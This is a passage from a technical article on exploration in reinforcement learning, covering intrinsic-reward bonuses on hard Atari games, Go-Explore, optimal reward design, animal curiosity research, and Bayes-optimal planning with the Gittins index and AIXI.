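The Agent57 paper also tested a version of R2D2, the underlying agent, without intrinsic reward. Its controller chose only among discount factors. The table compares average scores on the seven hard games.

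| Game | Average human | R2D2 with controller, no bonus | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 3,000 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 40,700 | 79,716 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 2,259 | 2,624 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 21,068 | 19,214 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 67,306 | 44,200 |
| Freeway | 30 | 34 | 33 |

The agent without an intrinsic reward beat the human baseline on 54 of the 57 games, including Skiing, and fell short on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. Its median score across all the games was higher than Agent57's. This comparison is good evidence that the intrinsic reward helped on those three games and that most of the Atari set did not require one.

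Later work greatly reduced the amount of play needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that an agent called MEME scored about 41,000 on the game Alien after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion.

### Several bonuses on the same learner

Studies that introduced new bonuses had often also changed the learning algorithm, the amount of training and the version of the game. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, kept these fixed. They used Rainbow, an improved DQN, and compared ε-greedy exploration alone with ε-greedy plus one of several bonuses. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, and the results are averages over five runs.

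| Game | ε-greedy alone | With pseudo-count | With ICM | With RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −36 | −2 |

The bonuses greatly improved performance on Montezuma's Revenge, the game on which researchers usually developed and tuned them. No bonus meaningfully improved performance on the other six hard games. Across 60 games, the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse overall. Bonuses helped on some games, such as Seaquest, where the pseudo-count raised the score from about 16,000 to 27,000, but losses on other games roughly cancelled these gains.

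Taïga and colleagues tested whether tuning explained the bonuses' weak results. They retuned the pseudo-count and RND on five other games, and the bonuses still helped on only a few. They also extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and a handful of easier ones. On the hard games, the longer training clearly helped only RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

One possible explanation is that Rainbow already provided some of the bonus's benefit. It stores its experience and retrains more often on the moments it predicted badly, so it can learn many times from a rare reward without having to reach it again. The 2016 list of hard games reflected what DQN with ε-greedy exploration could not do. By the time of this comparison, a stronger learner could do well on some of those games with the same crude exploration.

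The study is a limited test of intrinsic rewards. Like the 2019 benchmark described earlier, it left out techniques that had helped RND, and it did not test a bonus that restarts in every episode, like NGU's. All the agents scored about zero on Pitfall!, so neither these bonuses nor ε-greedy exploration was enough there. The Agent57 comparison suggests that a different intrinsic reward with a different learner could succeed.

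### Starting from a human's route

Another way to reach a rare reward is to let a person find it first. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* used human play for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye in 2016. Two years later, Salimans and Chen trained an agent from a single recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent started every episode from a situation in the recording and learned to maximise the score rather than copy the player's actions.

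The trick is to begin near the end of the recording, where the next reward is close, and to move the starting point back as the agent learns. In the combination lock with 20 positions, the agent would first start at the last position and press at random until the lock opened. It would keep the right button and then start one position earlier. On average it would press one wrong button at each position, and each right one would let it play out the rest of the lock. The total is

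20 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 230 presses

compared with about two million if it always started from the beginning and pressed at random. The work now grows roughly with the square of the lock's length instead of doubling with every position.

The agent was trained without an intrinsic reward and scored 74,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, higher than any previously published result. A recording of the game had already shown which places were worth reaching, so the agent did not solve the exploration problem by itself. Training also required a simulator that could start from any moment in the recording.

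### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore produces such recordings without a person. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues designed it to address two faults they saw in earlier methods (*First return, then explore*, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021). In "detachment", the agent loses track of a promising area, for example because the bonus that led there has faded. In "derailment", the agent has learned a way back to the area, but its exploratory actions throw it off course. An agent that picks a random action 5% of the time will complete a 100-step route without a random pick only about once in 170 attempts.

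Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen image to a coarse greyscale picture, and all the images that produce the same picture count as one "cell". For each cell, the archive stores a game state and the actions that led to it. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for those it has rarely visited.
2. It returns to that cell by loading the saved state of the game.
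3. It explores from there for up to 100 random actions, repeating its previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it has found one that scores more or is shorter.

In the combination lock, the program would only have to get past each position once. It could then load that point and try the next button, instead of getting through all the earlier positions again by luck.

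This stage produces a set of routes, but a route that works in one exact replay may fail if the game changes slightly. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore trained a policy with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method, using the routes in place of human recordings. During this training and in the final tests, the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the stored routes averaged 24,758 points, and the trained policies averaged 43,791. The method used no game-specific knowledge, but it took 2 billion frames to find the routes and another 10 billion to train each policy. The policies beat the average human on all 11 games the study focused on, including all seven in the hard group. The margin was small on Pitfall!, where the policies scored 6,954 points and the average human scored 6,463.

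The scores rose much further when the researchers defined cells by features they knew to be important. For Montezuma's Revenge, these were the level, the room, the character's position and the keys it held. The program also chose cells more often if they had unexplored neighbours, more keys or a higher level. The trained policies then averaged 1,731,645 points, about 40 times the score without this knowledge and more than the human record. On Pitfall!, defining cells by room and position raised the average to 102,571. The definition of cells therefore greatly affected the scores, although on Montezuma's Revenge the better rule for choosing cells also contributed.

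Loading saved states gives Go-Explore an advantage that Agent57 did not have. To check how much depended on it, Ecoffet and colleagues built a version that learns a policy for returning to a chosen cell. With the game-specific cells, it averaged 20,093 on Pitfall! and 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge. Both scores are much lower than those of the version that loads states, but still far above the human baseline. The policy also helped with exploration. Once it had learned to get past obstacles, giving it new goals led to about four times as many new cells as taking random actions.

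These scores are not directly comparable with Agent57's. Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57's tests did not randomly repeat actions, which makes the games easier. Badia and colleagues count the first version of Go-Explore among methods that use hand-made features or other special advantages to avoid the exploration problem.

### Is an archive a form of curiosity?

In the main version of Go-Explore, the chance of picking a cell is proportional to

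W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C is the number of exploration steps (runs of step 3) in which the program has visited the cell. A cell with C = 0 is ten times as likely to be picked as one with C = 99. Apart from the added 1, this is the formula for a count-based novelty bonus, so it is reasonable to ask whether Go-Explore is just another curious agent.

Its behaviour is curious in the sense that it acts to find things out, but W only determines where the next attempt begins. W is not a reward, because in the first stage no policy learns to maximise it and no value estimate includes it. The policy trained afterwards learns from the game's score, so there is no novelty bonus that would need removing or that could make the finished agent prefer a new room to a valuable one.

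Ecoffet and colleagues tested this difference on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door. The only reward came when the object was in place. Go-Explore found successful routes for every shelf within 20 million frames. An ordinary learning agent, trained with a bonus of 1/√n for entering the same cells, never found the reward in 2 billion frames. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, so it couldn't reach most of the remaining cells.

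The same preference for rarely visited places therefore worked for choosing where to start but failed as a reward. Ecoffet and colleagues blame derailment for the failure. However, only Go-Explore could load saved states, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between the two agents came from the missing reward signal.

The version that walks back to its cells is a less clear case. Its agent receives a reward of 1 for each intermediate goal on the way and 3 for reaching the chosen cell, regardless of the game's score. By the definition used here, this is an intrinsic reward of the competence-based type, which is given for reaching goals. It doesn't reward novelty, since the agent earns it by following a route it already knows. The preference for unfamiliar places comes from the archive, and the reward trains the agent to reach them.

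The method also needs a way to decide which differences between places matter. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on it, describes the archive as a collection of "interestingly different" game states. The original Atari version treats states as different when their coarse pictures differ, while in the version with game knowledge, the researchers choose which differences count. Novelty bonuses depend on a similar choice when they count states or turn images into features.

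### What the three remaining games required

A planner that learns only from its own experience still needs to explore. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to search ahead before acting. MuZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. According to the scores that Badia and colleagues list, it beat the human baseline on 51 Atari games but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! and 0.4 on Venture. Even a planner that searches many steps ahead has no reason to head for a key if its model hasn't learned from experience that keys bring points. R-max avoids this problem by treating untried actions as rewarding in its model.

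MuZero, Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration, and R2D2 without a bonus all scored below the average human on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. These agents learn in different ways, but none was designed to seek out unfamiliar places. Agent57 and Go-Explore were, and both beat the human baseline on all three games. On Montezuma's Revenge, a recording of human play could guide the agent instead. These results are strong evidence that the games required some source of directed exploration.

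The evidence for any particular intrinsic reward is much weaker. Go-Explore needed no reward for novelty, and the demonstration agent needed no intrinsic reward of any kind. R2D2 beat the human baseline without an intrinsic reward on Venture, Gravitar, Solaris and Freeway, which are all labeled hard-exploration games.

The alternatives relied on saved game states or recordings of successful runs, which an agent may not have elsewhere. A delivery robot has to walk back to the storeroom instead of loading a saved state, and it has no recording of a successful run in a building it has never entered. Agent57 needed neither, but it trained on billions of frames. Atari also lets an agent start again after every fatal mistake, so these results provide little evidence about exploring where a mistake is permanent.

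## When does a designer gain by making exploration rewarding in itself?

A novelty bonus raised the score in some Atari games and lowered it in others. Around 2010, a group led by Satinder Singh used much smaller problems to study when an agent does better on a task by learning from a reward other than the task's own.

### Separating the score from the reward

Singh and colleagues distinguish two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. Fitness is the score that a designer, or natural selection, gives the agent's whole life. The reward is the signal the agent learns from during that life. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

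r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a life in which the agent learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The average is over chance events and all the environments the agent might be in.

The search always includes a reward equal to the agent's fitness gains as they occur. The best reward in the set therefore can't do worse than this one, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does better.

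One experiment placed a Q-learning agent with ε-greedy exploration in a grid of 36 cells with boxes in two of the corners. The boxes could be in different corners in each life. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which assigned numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of two boxes. In one version of the experiment, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, with no food for the first 10,000. The best reward function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on whether both boxes were open. It gave −0.01 for being hungry with a box half open and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise, so opening even an empty box reduced the penalty. The agent spent the first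 half opening boxes and already knew its way to them when the food appeared. It then ran back and forth between the two, while an agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box.

The search found a reward for play partly because the researchers let the reward depend on the state of the boxes and chose the closing probability so that visiting both boxes would be worthwhile. The search also took more than 100 billion steps in the version where food was always present, since it tested 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments for 10,000 steps each. Natural selection can spread that much testing over many generations, but a designer needs a fast simulator or a reward that also works on new tasks.

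### When an agent cannot plan far enough

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) hypothesized that a separate reward helps bounded agents, meaning agents with limits on planning, memory, representation or data.

In their first experiment, a simulated bird lives in a grid of nine cells, divided into three corridors that each have a dead end on the right. One corridor has a worm at its dead end. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the dead end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

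The bird can see the worm and learns a model of what its own actions do, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it plans three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, no plan it considers leads to any reward. All its actions are tied, so it picks one at random. The researchers gave it this internal reward instead:

r = β_E·(1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c·(1 − 1/c)

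Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second part of the reward is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago. A count-based bonus shrinks with every visit, but this part recovers while the bird is elsewhere, so the bird never stops exploring.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, the bird ignores reward and moves at random, so changing the reward made no difference. At depth 8 and above, it can always find a plan that ends with a worm, and the task reward alone was optimal. At intermediate depths, the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

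The bird could see where the worm was, so it wasn't gathering information about it. The internal reward made the bird move systematically through the corridors until the worm came within its planning range. This is evidence that a reward for exploring can help an agent that can't plan far ahead, even when it has little left to find out.

### When the agent's model is wrong

In the second experiment, the bird could plan practically without limit but could see the worm only when both were in the same cell. Two further experiments let the bird see the worm but gave it a different kind of faulty model. The table shows worms eaten per step.

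| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark room | Windy cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Planner with task reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Planner with best internal reward | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

With the task reward, the planning bird in the hidden-worm experiment ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps on average, while random movement would yield about 1,200. Deep planning didn't help because the bird treated its current observation as the full state of the world and kept no record of which corridors it had checked since its last meal.

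Suppose the bird finds its first worm in the top corridor. Its model now gives some chance of finding a worm there and none in the other two corridors. The bird keeps returning to the top corridor, but the new worm is always in one of the other two and stays there until the bird eats it. After 99 failed visits, the model still gives the top corridor a chance of 1 in 100, which is higher than the zero it gives the others. Planning further ahead only makes the bird follow this faulty model more consistently.

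The best internal reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird hadn't tried recently. It sent the bird through all the corridors in turn, even though the model still predicted worms in the wrong places. The reference agent did even better because it remembered where it had looked and planned using its beliefs about where the worm could be.

In the dark-room experiment, the bird couldn't distinguish two neighbouring cells in the middle of the grid. With the task reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward combined a large penalty for places where the model's predictions were persistently wrong (−0.963), a small bonus for actions the bird had seldom tried (0.047), and a reward for eating (0.267). With this reward, the bird took the long way round. The reward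 is nearly the opposite of one for surprise, since the bird does best by avoiding what its model cannot learn.

In the windy world, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, an effect the bird's model couldn't represent. The weights found for the dark room yielded 0.0782 worms per step here, almost as many as the weights found for the windy world. This is encouraging for a designer who can't repeat the search for every task, although the two worlds were very similar. The reference agent in both was the best one that avoided the troublesome cells.

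In a fifth experiment, the agent had to swing up a two-jointed arm, a standard control problem. Adding a reward for the height of the arm's tip helped except when the agent's value estimates were at their coarsest. That reward is for progress on the task rather than for exploration.

### Does the gain disappear when the limits do?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, for many environments and kinds of limits on the agent, the best bounded agent with a freely chosen reward does strictly better than the best bounded agent with the task reward. They also conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate reward, so the benefit should shrink as a designer relaxes the agent's limits.

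The claim about unbounded agents is nearly true by definition, because the unbounded set contains every possible rule for choosing actions from past experience, including the best one. It is less certain how the benefit of an exploration reward changes as a bounded agent becomes more capable. In the first experiment, the benefit grew from nothing at depth 0 before shrinking to nothing at depth 8, so a slightly better planner can benefit more from the reward. In the hidden-worm experiment, the bird could plan practically without limit but was still limited in what it could represent, and with the task reward it did far worse than chance. A designer who knows only that an agent has become more capable therefore can't tell whether it needs the extra reward more or less.

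The experiments also compare the agent with an internal reward to a conventional agent rather than to the best possible bounded agent, which would be too hard to find. Better settings might close part of the gap. In the hidden-worm experiment, the planner would have eaten far more worms if it had sometimes moved at random. Even so, the agent with the internal reward ate 12 times as many worms as one that moved purely at random.

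A short lifetime also limits an agent and can make exploration not worth the time. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry them to a pond and use them to catch fish, worth 1 each. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function gave a high reward for eating worms and a heavy penalty for eating fish, reversing the designer's preferences, because an agent that learned to fish would have had too little time left to benefit. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function encouraged fishing and penalised eating worms. An agent rewarded according to the designer's own preferences did best by eating worms until the lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

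These results explain why a designer might not want the potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, which leave the best policy unchanged. That guarantee helps little if the agent will never reach the best policy, and a reward that permanently changes what the agent pursues can then be better.

Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument about people from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. In this argument, a person who perfectly understood the world's causal structure would have the most descendants by valuing descendants alone. Without that understanding, also valuing intermediate things such as food and sex gives an evolutionary advantage. Exploration could be another such thing.

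### What animals suggest

Under certain conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar places before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues use these findings to argue that exploration is rewarding in itself, not only because an animal has learned that it leads to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have much chance to learn such a connection. A learned reward also normally loses its power if the food stops coming, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding.

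More recent experiments are also good evidence that some animals have a built-in drive to explore. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) cites monkeys that give up juice for information about future rewards and people who risk an electric shock to learn how a magic trick works. These experiments don't show what the drive measures, or that it increased the fitness of the animals' ancestors.

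Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, looked for the intrinsic reward that best reproduces how fruit flies explore. They trained agents in a simulated fly body on 20 intrinsic rewards, with no task reward. The agents chose among seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning and grooming. The researchers then compared the agents with recordings from nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark. In the real flies, activity in one brain region predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead with 66.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

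Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction. Kutscher and colleagues conclude that DIAYN, which rewards an agent for having several recognisable skills, matched the flies best. Its nine tested skills differed widely in how often they turned left or right, much as the nine flies did. They suggest that each fly's small brain may favour one fairly fixed strategy, and that the population explores more widely because its members differ.

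Which method best matches the flies depends on the measure. Turns could be predicted with 82.1% accuracy from DIAYN's internal activity and 74.7% from its past movements, compared with 66.5% and 60.5% for the flies. Never Give Up, the novelty-seeking method behind Agent57, was closer to the flies on both measures, at 65.4% and 66.3%. DIAYN ranked higher because it matched the flies in the ratio between the two figures and in its range of turning habits.

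If the conclusion holds, the intrinsic reward that best describes a fly's exploration isn't a reward for novelty or information. But the study only measures how closely the agents' behavior resembles a fly's. No agent had to find food or survive, so the results can't show that such a reward helps a fly, or that flies learn from one. Inherited turning habits could produce the same variety.

### Choosing what kind of exploration to reward

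A designer who rewards exploration has to choose how. Gruaz and colleagues compared rewards for novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment, plus two more recent proposals. One rewards unlikely outcomes together with varied actions, and the other rewards states that are hard to reach from elsewhere.

The agents explored artificial worlds with 100 states, arranged as rooms and corridors. Some worlds had a "sink" room that was easy to fall into, some had a "source" room with many exits, and some had a room where actions had partly random results. The researchers measured how many states an agent discovered in 2,000 steps, how accurate its world model became, and how evenly it spread its visits. Spreading visits evenly matters in a changing world because it minimises the average time before the agent returns to a state. The bird's reward for actions it hadn't tried recently served a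 similar purpose.

Across 135 further types of world, information gain was the best single reward on average for discovering states and building an accurate model, and novelty was the best for spreading visits evenly. But the ranking depended heavily on the layout. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states when the states outside a sink room formed a straight line, but among the worst when they formed a branching tree. An agent rewarded for novelty sometimes takes a known route to a rarely visited state instead of trying an action it has never taken, so it can miss whole branches.

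The empowerment agents did poorly throughout because, like the one in the grid world with lava and ice, they avoided places they didn't know. In an earlier, 2024 version of the study, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea also gave the agents a correct model of the world from the start. The empowerment agents then spent most of their time in the source room, where they had the most options.

An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best of the six rewards tested on all three main measures in every type of world. Gruaz and colleagues report that the mixture also did very well at collecting extrinsic rewards. This makes it a sensible default for a designer who knows little about the task, at least in small worlds where the agent can list every state. But the three main measures all score exploration itself, so they can't show when a designer would do better without an exploration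 reward.

### Letting the agent choose its own goals

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the reward or the set of rewards to search. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a way for an agent to set its own goals. The agent picks a state as its goal, earns a reward of 1 for reaching it, and then picks another. To decide between goals, it uses the expected prediction error, which is the discounted sum of future errors in its predictions of reward. If the agent's estimates stay fixed while it adds up the errors, the sum reduces to

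U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s)

V(s) is the return the agent would get from state s when pursuing the goal, and V̂(s) is the agent's current estimate of V(s).

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a goal in two steps, which is worth 0.81 at γ = 0.9, but it estimates the value at only 0.3. The goal then scores the difference, 0.51. Once the estimate rises to 0.81, the goal scores zero and the robot moves on to another. A goal that it correctly believes to be impossible also scores zero. If the estimate is too high, the score is negative, so the robot avoids the goal. An agent rewarded for errors in either direction might seek out such goals.

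Gershman connects the idea to experiments with children aged four and five. When researchers asked them to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach, but when invited to play a game to get a pencil, they tended to choose one they had to jump for. This suggests that children who are free to choose look for goals that test their abilities. The result doesn't single out expected prediction error as the reward, because a reward for learning progress could lead to the same choice.

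Choosing a goal this way is also difficult in practice, because the agent has to predict which of its estimates are too low before it has the experience that would correct them. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a complete algorithm, and leaves open how well it would cope with a very large number of possible goals. The formula also doesn't refer to a designer's task, so an agent could keep mastering new goals without ever choosing one that the designer needs.

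## Can planning do the work of curiosity?

The delivery robot read the notice board because it could calculate in advance how much the answer would add to its expected reward. An agent can make the same calculation for any action with an uncertain result, and it will then explore only to earn the task reward.

Suppose an agent has N pulls to divide between two levers. The safe lever pays 0.5 every time. The unknown lever pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to its paying 1. The expected payoff from pulling the unknown lever is therefore 0.3, so an agent that looks only one pull ahead will never choose it.

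But the first pull also shows which kind of lever it is. If it pays 1, the agent keeps pulling it, and if it pays 0, the agent goes back to the safe lever. Each later pull is then worth 0.3·1 + 0.7·0.5 = 0.65 on average, so trying the unknown lever first yields

0.3 + 0.65(N − 1)

compared with 0.5N for staying with the safe one.

| Pulls (N) | Safe lever only | Unknown lever first |
|---|---|---|
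| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 64.65 |

The unknown lever is worth trying when N is at least 3. The agent should try it on the first pull, because waiting leaves fewer pulls in which to use what it learns.

### What information is worth

The trial lowers the expected reward of the current pull by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3, but raises the expected reward of every later pull by 0.15. This gain is the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in later decisions from learning something now. With two pulls still to come, it totals 0.30, which is more than the 0.2 lost on the trial.

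Information gain doesn't measure usefulness, so the first pull gains 0.88 bits whether one pull remains or a thousand. If the safe lever gave a reward of 1, that information would be useless, because the unknown lever could at best match the safe one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes optimal exploration as reducing only the uncertainty that keeps the agent from getting higher future returns.

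In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) define the value of information for any task as the return the best possible learner could expect from its current position, given everything it has observed, minus the return it could expect from the same position with its initial beliefs. An agent may learn a great deal from watching television, but that information can have zero value for its task. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value because it leaves less of the maze to search.

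### Planning over beliefs

If the agent knows which kind of lever it has, it has nothing to explore and only needs to work out the best sequence of actions. A chess program that knows the rules is in this position. If the agent doesn't know, it could plan as though its best guess were certain. It would then treat the unknown lever as one with a reward of 0.3 and never pull it, however far ahead it looked. MuZero, which scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, had a learned model but did not plan how its actions would improve that model.

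A planner that explores has to treat its beliefs as part of its situation. Let V_n(b) be the best expected reward from n pulls when the agent believes with probability b that the unknown lever pays. Then

V_n(b) = max{ 0.5 + V_{n−1}(b),  b·(1 + V_{n−1}(1)) + (1 − b)·V_{n−1}(0) }

The first option is to pull the safe lever, which leaves the belief unchanged. The second is to pull the unknown lever, which moves the belief to 1 or 0. Working backward from the last pull gives V₂(0.3) = 1.0 and V₃(0.3) = 1.6, as in the table.

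The general version is the Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which each state combines the agent's place in the environment with its beliefs about how the environment works. As *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) explains, the agent may not know the rules of the environment, but it knows the rules of this larger process, because Bayes' rule determines how each observation will change its beliefs. An ordinary planning method could therefore solve it in principle.

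Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can eat. In one case in ten, a neighbouring bush has better food, but going there uses energy. Being at the bush after finding nothing is a separate state, in which the caterpillar knows it should go back to the weed and stay there. It can plan for this return before it sets out.

A plan that is optimal in this process is called Bayes-optimal. It still earns less than an agent that knew the environment from the start, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, because finding out may take extra actions. In the lever example, an informed agent would average 0.65N. The planner averages 0.35 less for any N from 3 upwards because of its one trial.

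### The Gittins index

With many unknown levers, the agent would have to plan over every combination of beliefs about them. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found a way to score each lever separately. A lever's score, now called its Gittins index, is the guaranteed reward per pull at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the lever first, with the option to switch to the guaranteed reward later.

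For the unknown lever, with a discount factor γ and no limit on the number of pulls, the index λ satisfies

λ/(1 − γ) = 0.3·1/(1 − γ) + 0.7·γλ/(1 − γ)

The left side is the guaranteed payment forever. On the right, the lever either pays 1 forever or pays nothing once, after which the agent takes the guaranteed payment. Solving for λ gives

λ = 0.3/(1 − 0.7γ)

At γ = 0.9, the index is 0.81, although the lever's average payment is 0.3. The excess of 0.51 acts like an exploration bonus and makes the agent choose this lever over the safe one at 0.5. After one pull, the index equals the lever's payment, exactly 1 or 0, so the bonus disappears. At γ = 0.5, the index is only 0.46, so the agent chooses the safe lever.

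Gittins proved that always pulling the lever with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward, provided the levers are independent and only the one the agent pulls can change. The size of the bonus follows from the task reward, the agent's beliefs and the discount factor, so nobody has to choose it. The agent never receives the bonus as reward, so it cannot pursue the bonus instead of the task.

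### Why bonuses come back

The index depends on considering one lever at a time. In most environments, one action changes what the others will lead to, so the agent has to plan over all its beliefs together. The number of possible beliefs grows very quickly. Even with ten levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0 with unknown odds, there are about 46 quadrillion possible tallies of wins and losses after 50 pulls. *Bayes-CPACE* (Lee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2018) states that computing an exact optimal Bayesian policy is intractable.

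Their own method calculates values for a limited set of representative situations and beliefs, and assumes that similar ones have similar values. The method in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) instead draws a possible environment from the agent's beliefs, simulates a future in it, and repeats this many times with fresh draws. The average result approaches the Bayes-optimal answer as the number of simulations goes to infinity. With a limited number, the agent may miss a discovery whose benefit comes only after a long sequence of actions.

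A bonus can make up for this. Lidayan and colleagues point out that common learning algorithms ignore the value of information, and interpret bonuses for novelty, prediction error and information gain as rough estimates of it. They show that a learner's total shortfall is the sum, over all its steps, of how much worse its action was than the best one, using the values that a planner over beliefs would compute. A bonus therefore helps when it moves the agent towards actions with higher values, and does harm when it moves the agent towards actions with lower ones, as happens in front of a noisy television. An exploration reward helped the short-sighted bird that Sorg and colleagues studied for a related reason, because the bird couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach the worm.

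Lidayan and colleagues also extend the older proof that potential-based rewards are safe. In their version, the potential may depend on the agent's whole history, including how many different places it has visited, and the bonus still leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged. For ordinary training on one environment, their guarantee also requires the potential to have an upper limit and never decrease.

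Some researchers combine planning with bonuses. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner that simulates futures with an uncertain model and adds a bonus for information gain to the task reward. An exact planner over beliefs wouldn't need the bonus. The paper reports that this approximate planner did substantially better than the alternatives on tasks with sparse rewards.

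### When the best plan is to stop looking

Even a perfect planner can miss the best option. At γ = 0.5, the agent with two levers never tries the unknown one, so three times in ten it gets half the reward it could have earned. Its plan was still optimal, because given its beliefs and discount factor, trying the unknown lever had a lower expected return than staying with the known one.

A planner can also give up after a failed attempt. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and another whose reward is 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second reward staying at 0 forever and 1/4 to it being 1 from the start, and divides the rest among all later starting times. At γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the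 start has a discounted average value of 0.5875 per step, so the agent should explore. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 102/103 sure that the reward will always be 0. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent never tries again and won't find out if the reward changes to 1 at step 101.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI takes planning over beliefs to its theoretical limit. It is a mathematical definition of an agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI assigns some initial probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. Hutter conjectured that it would come to act optimally, at least on average over time, in any such environment. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved this conjecture and extended the result to any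 fixed choice of initial probabilities. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), the key step in the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

The initial probabilities, or prior, can prevent exploration. Suppose the agent with two levers also believes, with probability 0.9, that touching the unknown lever will end all payments forever. After a trial, each later pull would be worth 0.1·0.65 = 0.065 on average, so no number of remaining pulls makes the trial worthwhile. The agent will therefore always pull the safe lever, and because this never tests the belief, the agent will never revise it.

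Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, build "dogmatic" priors that make AIXI follow any computable policy they choose, for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. With such a prior, AIXI could predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. They regard these priors as unnatural, but nobody has found a prior that is clearly the natural one. However, the Bayes-optimal policy does approach the best one if the agent can always get from any state to any other and looks further and further ahead as time passes.

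Planning can therefore replace a curiosity reward if the aim is to do as well as possible given the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will correct mistaken beliefs.

### Agents that must try everything

A stronger guarantee is asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment under consideration, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero, so it may still make occasional serious mistakes forever.

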